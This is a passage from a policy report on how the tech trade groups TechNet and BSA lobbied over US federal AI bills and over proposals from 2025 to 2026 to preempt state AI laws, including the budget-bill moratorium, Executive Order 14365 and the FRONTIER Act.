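| Federal AI Risk Management Act | Backed its approach | Did not endorse | Introduced in both chambers |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Welcomed it | Did not endorse | Passed Senate Commerce Committee |
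| National AI Commission Act | Lobbied on it; position unclear | Did not endorse | Referred to House Science Committee |
| CREATE AI Act | Praised the pilot programme | Endorsed | Passed committees in both chambers |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Signed joint letters | Endorsed | Passed Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Signed joint letter | Endorsed | Passed House Science Committee |

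The Senate Commerce Committee passed the Accountability Act on 31 July 2024, as the lead sponsor's office announced in *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024). Axios (2024) reported that by September the defence bill was one of the few remaining ways to pass technology legislation. Senate leaders filed a package of 93 amendments to it, some on AI, according to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). But neither the safety institute nor the research resource gained a permanent legal basis that year.

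Some of the ideas in these bills also appeared in other policies. Under Biden's executive order, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance requiring agencies to assess the impact of AI that affected people's rights or safety, which did part of what the Federal AI Risk Management Act was meant to do. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law that required risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments and set separate duties for developers and deployers, much like BSA's model. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became federal law in May 2025.

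The campaign for the research and testing bodies also continued into 2026. The Future of AI Innovation Act was back before Congress by February 2026, when supporters endorsed it in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young. By then, the Commerce Department had renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026, BSA (2026) was still asking senators to invest in the center and the research resource.

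### Did industry back mild rules to avoid stronger ones?

Public Citizen accused business of trying to control AI policy. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found that companies and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI-related issues in 2023, counting a lobbyist once for each client. This figure does not distinguish companies seeking stricter rules from those trying to stop them.

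The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another software trade group, urged Congress to pass a bill for a safety institute, a federal testing body with no regulatory powers, partly to head off state laws that might bring "onerous regulations and liability risk" (SIIA, 2024). SIIA spoke only for itself, but BSA and TechNet both signed the October letter with it.

The charge fits TechNet better than BSA. TechNet asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not endorse any bill that would have replaced them with general risk-management duties for AI companies. It argued that different rules in each state would hurt small companies most, because they have fewer lawyers and compliance staff than their larger competitors. That argument supports having one set of rules, but not any particular level of strictness.

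BSA asked Congress to impose duties on its own members, and in her September 2023 testimony Espinel did not ask it to override state laws. Her reason for supporting legislation was that businesses will buy AI only if they trust it, and that legal safeguards build trust. But the duties BSA proposed would have cost its members fairly little. BSA had worked with them on its 2021 guide to impact assessments, and some, such as Workday, already used the NIST framework. BSA may have sincerely wanted a law and also preferred one that its members could easily follow.

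## 2025 onward: the campaign to override state AI laws

State legislatures took up AI much faster than Congress did. In 2024, 45 states considered nearly 700 AI-related bills and 113 became law, according to a BSA count reported by Gold and Curi in *According To BSA* (2024). In 2025, states introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to figures from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade association, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

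TechNet claimed an 87 percent success rate on 808 state bills in 2025, including bills that were not about AI. About 88 percent of the AI bills in CCIA's count did not become law, so a group that opposed all of them would have had a similar success rate without persuading anyone. TechNet also supports some bills and seeks amendments to others, but the success rate cannot show how much difference its lobbying made.

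### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The first big attempt to override state AI laws began on 13 May 2025, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to President Trump's tax and budget bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for 10 years from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Tabin, 2025, *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*). Automated decision systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores tenants. The moratorium would have applied to both existing and new laws, and it contained no federal rules to replace them.

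Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to broadband money because this kind of budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, can include only provisions that concern federal spending or revenue. The Senate text of 5 June required states to accept the 10-year moratorium if they wanted funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. It was unclear how much money a state would risk by refusing. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, thought a later version probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at stake.

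TechNet campaigned openly for the moratorium, which it called a "pause". In June 2025 it published *Get the Facts*, a reply to critics with three main claims:

- States could still enforce laws on consumer protection, child safety, privacy and discrimination.
- Small companies would benefit most.
- In a poll by TechNet and Morning Consult, 76 percent of voters supported a single national standard for AI development.

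The first claim was only partly true. States could have kept applying general laws, such as bans on deceptive advertising, to companies that use AI, but the moratorium would have blocked many laws written specifically for AI. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, pointed to laws in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico that require political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles. TechNet described the measure as a pause on laws about AI "development", but many of these laws concern how people use AI. The poll is also limited evidence, because voters can prefer one national standard to 50 state ones and still object to having no AI-specific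 state rules while Congress writes that standard.

BSA was noticeably less supportive. In a statement on 26 June, BSA (2025) described the moratorium as an attempt to prevent "a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. It asked for "clear and consistent national standards" but did not endorse the moratorium.

On 9 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies sent Senate leaders a letter supporting the moratorium. Neither TechNet nor BSA signed it. Most of the signatories were state and local chambers of commerce, joined by national groups for meat producers, independent oil companies and makers of food equipment.

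TechNet did not speak for all of its AI members on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic, which had joined TechNet by mid-2024, publicly opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay in June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a 10-year moratorium was too blunt and that Congress should instead set a federal transparency standard for AI developers.

Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the measure. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, they told the Senate they could not support "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the measure with a five-year version. TechNet applauded their agreement because it would give Congress "the chance to advance a national AI framework". The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media led a letter, also signed by Encode AI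 and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), against adding a moratorium to a fast-moving bill under deadline pressure.

Blackburn then turned against the compromise, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted with the majority, so the margin reflects the collapse of the deal more than senators' views on preemption.

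Two weeks later, BSA's Aaron Cooper was still warning about a patchwork of 50 state laws. In Hilu (2025), *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Calls for Federal AI Framework*, he said the patchwork would make AI harder to use for the businesses adopting it, which are the customers of BSA's members.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the NDAA, the yearly defence bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

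TechNet issued a second *Get the Facts* around this time, now asking for "carefully crafted preemption provisions" within a federal framework. It said states would still be able to regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, and argued that separate state rules on copyright and training data could conflict with national copyright law. But TechNet's assurances were about "well-structured" preemption, so state officials could not tell from them what Scalise's provision would do. In early December, the White House was still working on a compromise.

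Opponents organised quickly:

- More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties urged Congress to leave preemption out of the bill.
- More than 250 organisations, including parents' groups, unions and artists, signed a letter that Demand Progress announced in *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).
- State attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

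The attorneys general cited AI-assisted scams, chatbots whose "delusional" answers endanger users' mental health, and inappropriate conversations with children. They wanted to keep the power to respond quickly to new risks like these. The California Attorney General (2025) sent congressional leaders a separate letter of opposition.

Republican leaders left preemption out of the defence bill in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article drew on a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws, in which industry was not the only side with funding. ARI, a leading opponent of preemption, was backed by donors concerned with AI safety.

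BSA praised the final bill as "a constructive step forward" for its measures on modernising government technology, although the bill contained no preemption.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after states have paid for broadband construction. Finally, it directed White House officials to draft a legislative proposal for a national framework.

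An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to block each law it challenges. The order therefore pressured state legislatures without giving companies a single set of rules.

TechNet called the order "an important step" and said Congress also needed to act. BSA (2025) welcomed the aim of a national approach and the legislative proposal. It did not mention the task force or the funding penalty, and it said the best way forward was "legislation grounded in areas of consensus". The National Conference of State Legislatures opposed any override "whether through executive action or legislation", in a statement reported by S&P Global (2025).

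### How the two positions differ

Both associations want federal law to override at least some state AI laws, but they disagree about the order in which things should happen. TechNet gave its fullest account of its position in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, a comment to the White House science office dated 27 October 2025. BSA set out its approach in *Preemption With Precision*, an article by Albright dated 21 January 2026.

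| Question | TechNet, October 2025 | BSA, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should preemption wait for a federal standard? | No. Freeze state laws on developing frontier models until one exists | Yes. Override state laws on an issue when Congress acts on that issue |
| Which state laws should it cover? | Laws on frontier-model development, and limits on using publicly available data | Only laws on the same issue as the federal law |
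| What should states keep? | Some high-risk consumer uses, where no existing rule applies | Areas such as consumer protection, fraud and workplace protections |
| What duties should replace state laws? | National testing standards; existing law first, new rules only for proven gaps | Mandatory safety frameworks and disclosure for frontier models |

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, to assess safety risks, publish safety documents and report incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. BSA proposed federal requirements broadly in line with both laws.

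The timing of relief from state laws affects how much pressure there is to pass a federal law. TechNet's proposal would give developers relief at once, with no end date, so they could easily tolerate years of delay in Congress. Under BSA's, they get no relief until Congress passes something, which gives them a reason to help write a law that can pass. BSA's position is therefore better evidence of a real wish for federal regulation.

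TechNet's proposed freeze, which was limited to frontier-model development, would also leave in place most of the state laws TechNet complained about. Its main examples of a patchwork were conflicting state definitions of "automated decision systems" and "high-risk AI", and differing rules on bias audits. Those laws mostly govern how organisations use AI. TechNet wanted a broader federal approach to deal with the rest, but it proposed few specific duties for companies. It asked agencies to treat compliance with the voluntary NIST framework as a sign that a company had met its legal obligations.

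BSA's rule is narrower but doesn't define "the same issue". If Congress regulates frontier-model safety, a court would have to decide whether a state law on chatbots and children addresses the same issue. BSA also suggested a safe harbour that would exempt companies from state transparency rules if they followed a voluntary federal disclosure standard. A state with stricter disclosure rules could then lose the power to enforce them against those companies.

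Other technology groups were closer to TechNet on timing. CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice all signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while it worked on a framework. Neither BSA nor TechNet signed. The letter contradicted the principle BSA had published a week earlier, which likely explains its absence. TechNet's absence is harder to explain, because the letter's request was close to its own.

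### Should there be one national rule?

The strongest argument for a national rule applies even if state laws are well written. A company that sells one product across the country will often design it to satisfy the strictest state. California legislators can then end up setting the rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. The Americans for Prosperity coalition made this argument about democratic accountability, and the Chamber of Commerce added that even states without AI laws may get more limited products.

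State requirements can also conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December 2026 in which CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would use to do it. He warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

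The industry's statistics are weaker evidence for preemption than its examples. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The Chamber cited a 2024 report in which 25 percent of small business owners said legal or compliance concerns kept them from using AI tools, but those concerns could also be about federal law, customers' contracts or copyright.

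Opponents answer that the states have acted while Congress has mostly failed to. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide federal law. He accepted a federal role for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He worried about even a temporary override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

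TechNet replies that general consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws would still protect people. That answers the claim that preemption would leave states powerless, but general laws do not require developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous failures.

Some opponents would accept a national standard if it were strong enough. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should match the best state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption, the rule that federal law wins when a state law contradicts it. States could still add requirements, which is a serious drawback for industry because companies could face different ones in every state. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework will help only if it is "a unifying, preemptive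 statute".

The case for a national rule is strongest for frontier-model safety. Few companies build these models, and an AI-assisted biological attack would not stop at a state border. But there are few state laws on the subject to reconcile. BSA's article discussed only two, California's and New York's, and said New York was already amending its law to match California's more closely. That agreement should make a federal law easier to write, but it also weakens the argument for freezing state laws before Congress has written one.

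### Federal bills in 2026

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) pointed out that the framework created no new obligations for companies. TechNet responded by asking for a law focused on high-risk uses and national security, with NIST writing the standards.

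In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive". TechNet was more cautious and said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation".

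The draft did not win over many critics of preemption. The Democratic co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", and the Consumer Federation of America objected that it would often stop states from protecting their residents.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft's Commerce Department provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to a release from Trahan's office. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

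Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but supported the new version because its preemption was narrower. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

On 19 November, Trahan announced a more fundamental change to the bill, which would now set a federal floor so that stronger state protections would survive. This is close to what Butler wants, but it conflicts with BSA's principle that a federal law should override state laws on the same issue. TechNet's members would also still face the differing state requirements they have spent two years trying to remove.

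In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws but place much heavier duties on developers. They would have to design advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe.

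| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Replace them with a national standard | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Override for three years | Draft; sponsors reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Originally barred new duties in three areas; revision keeps stronger state laws | In House committees; full revised text unpublished on 29 November |
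| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Override | Under negotiation; no text published by 14 September |

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any general law overriding state AI laws. Pending bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control the next House. States have continued to legislate. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.
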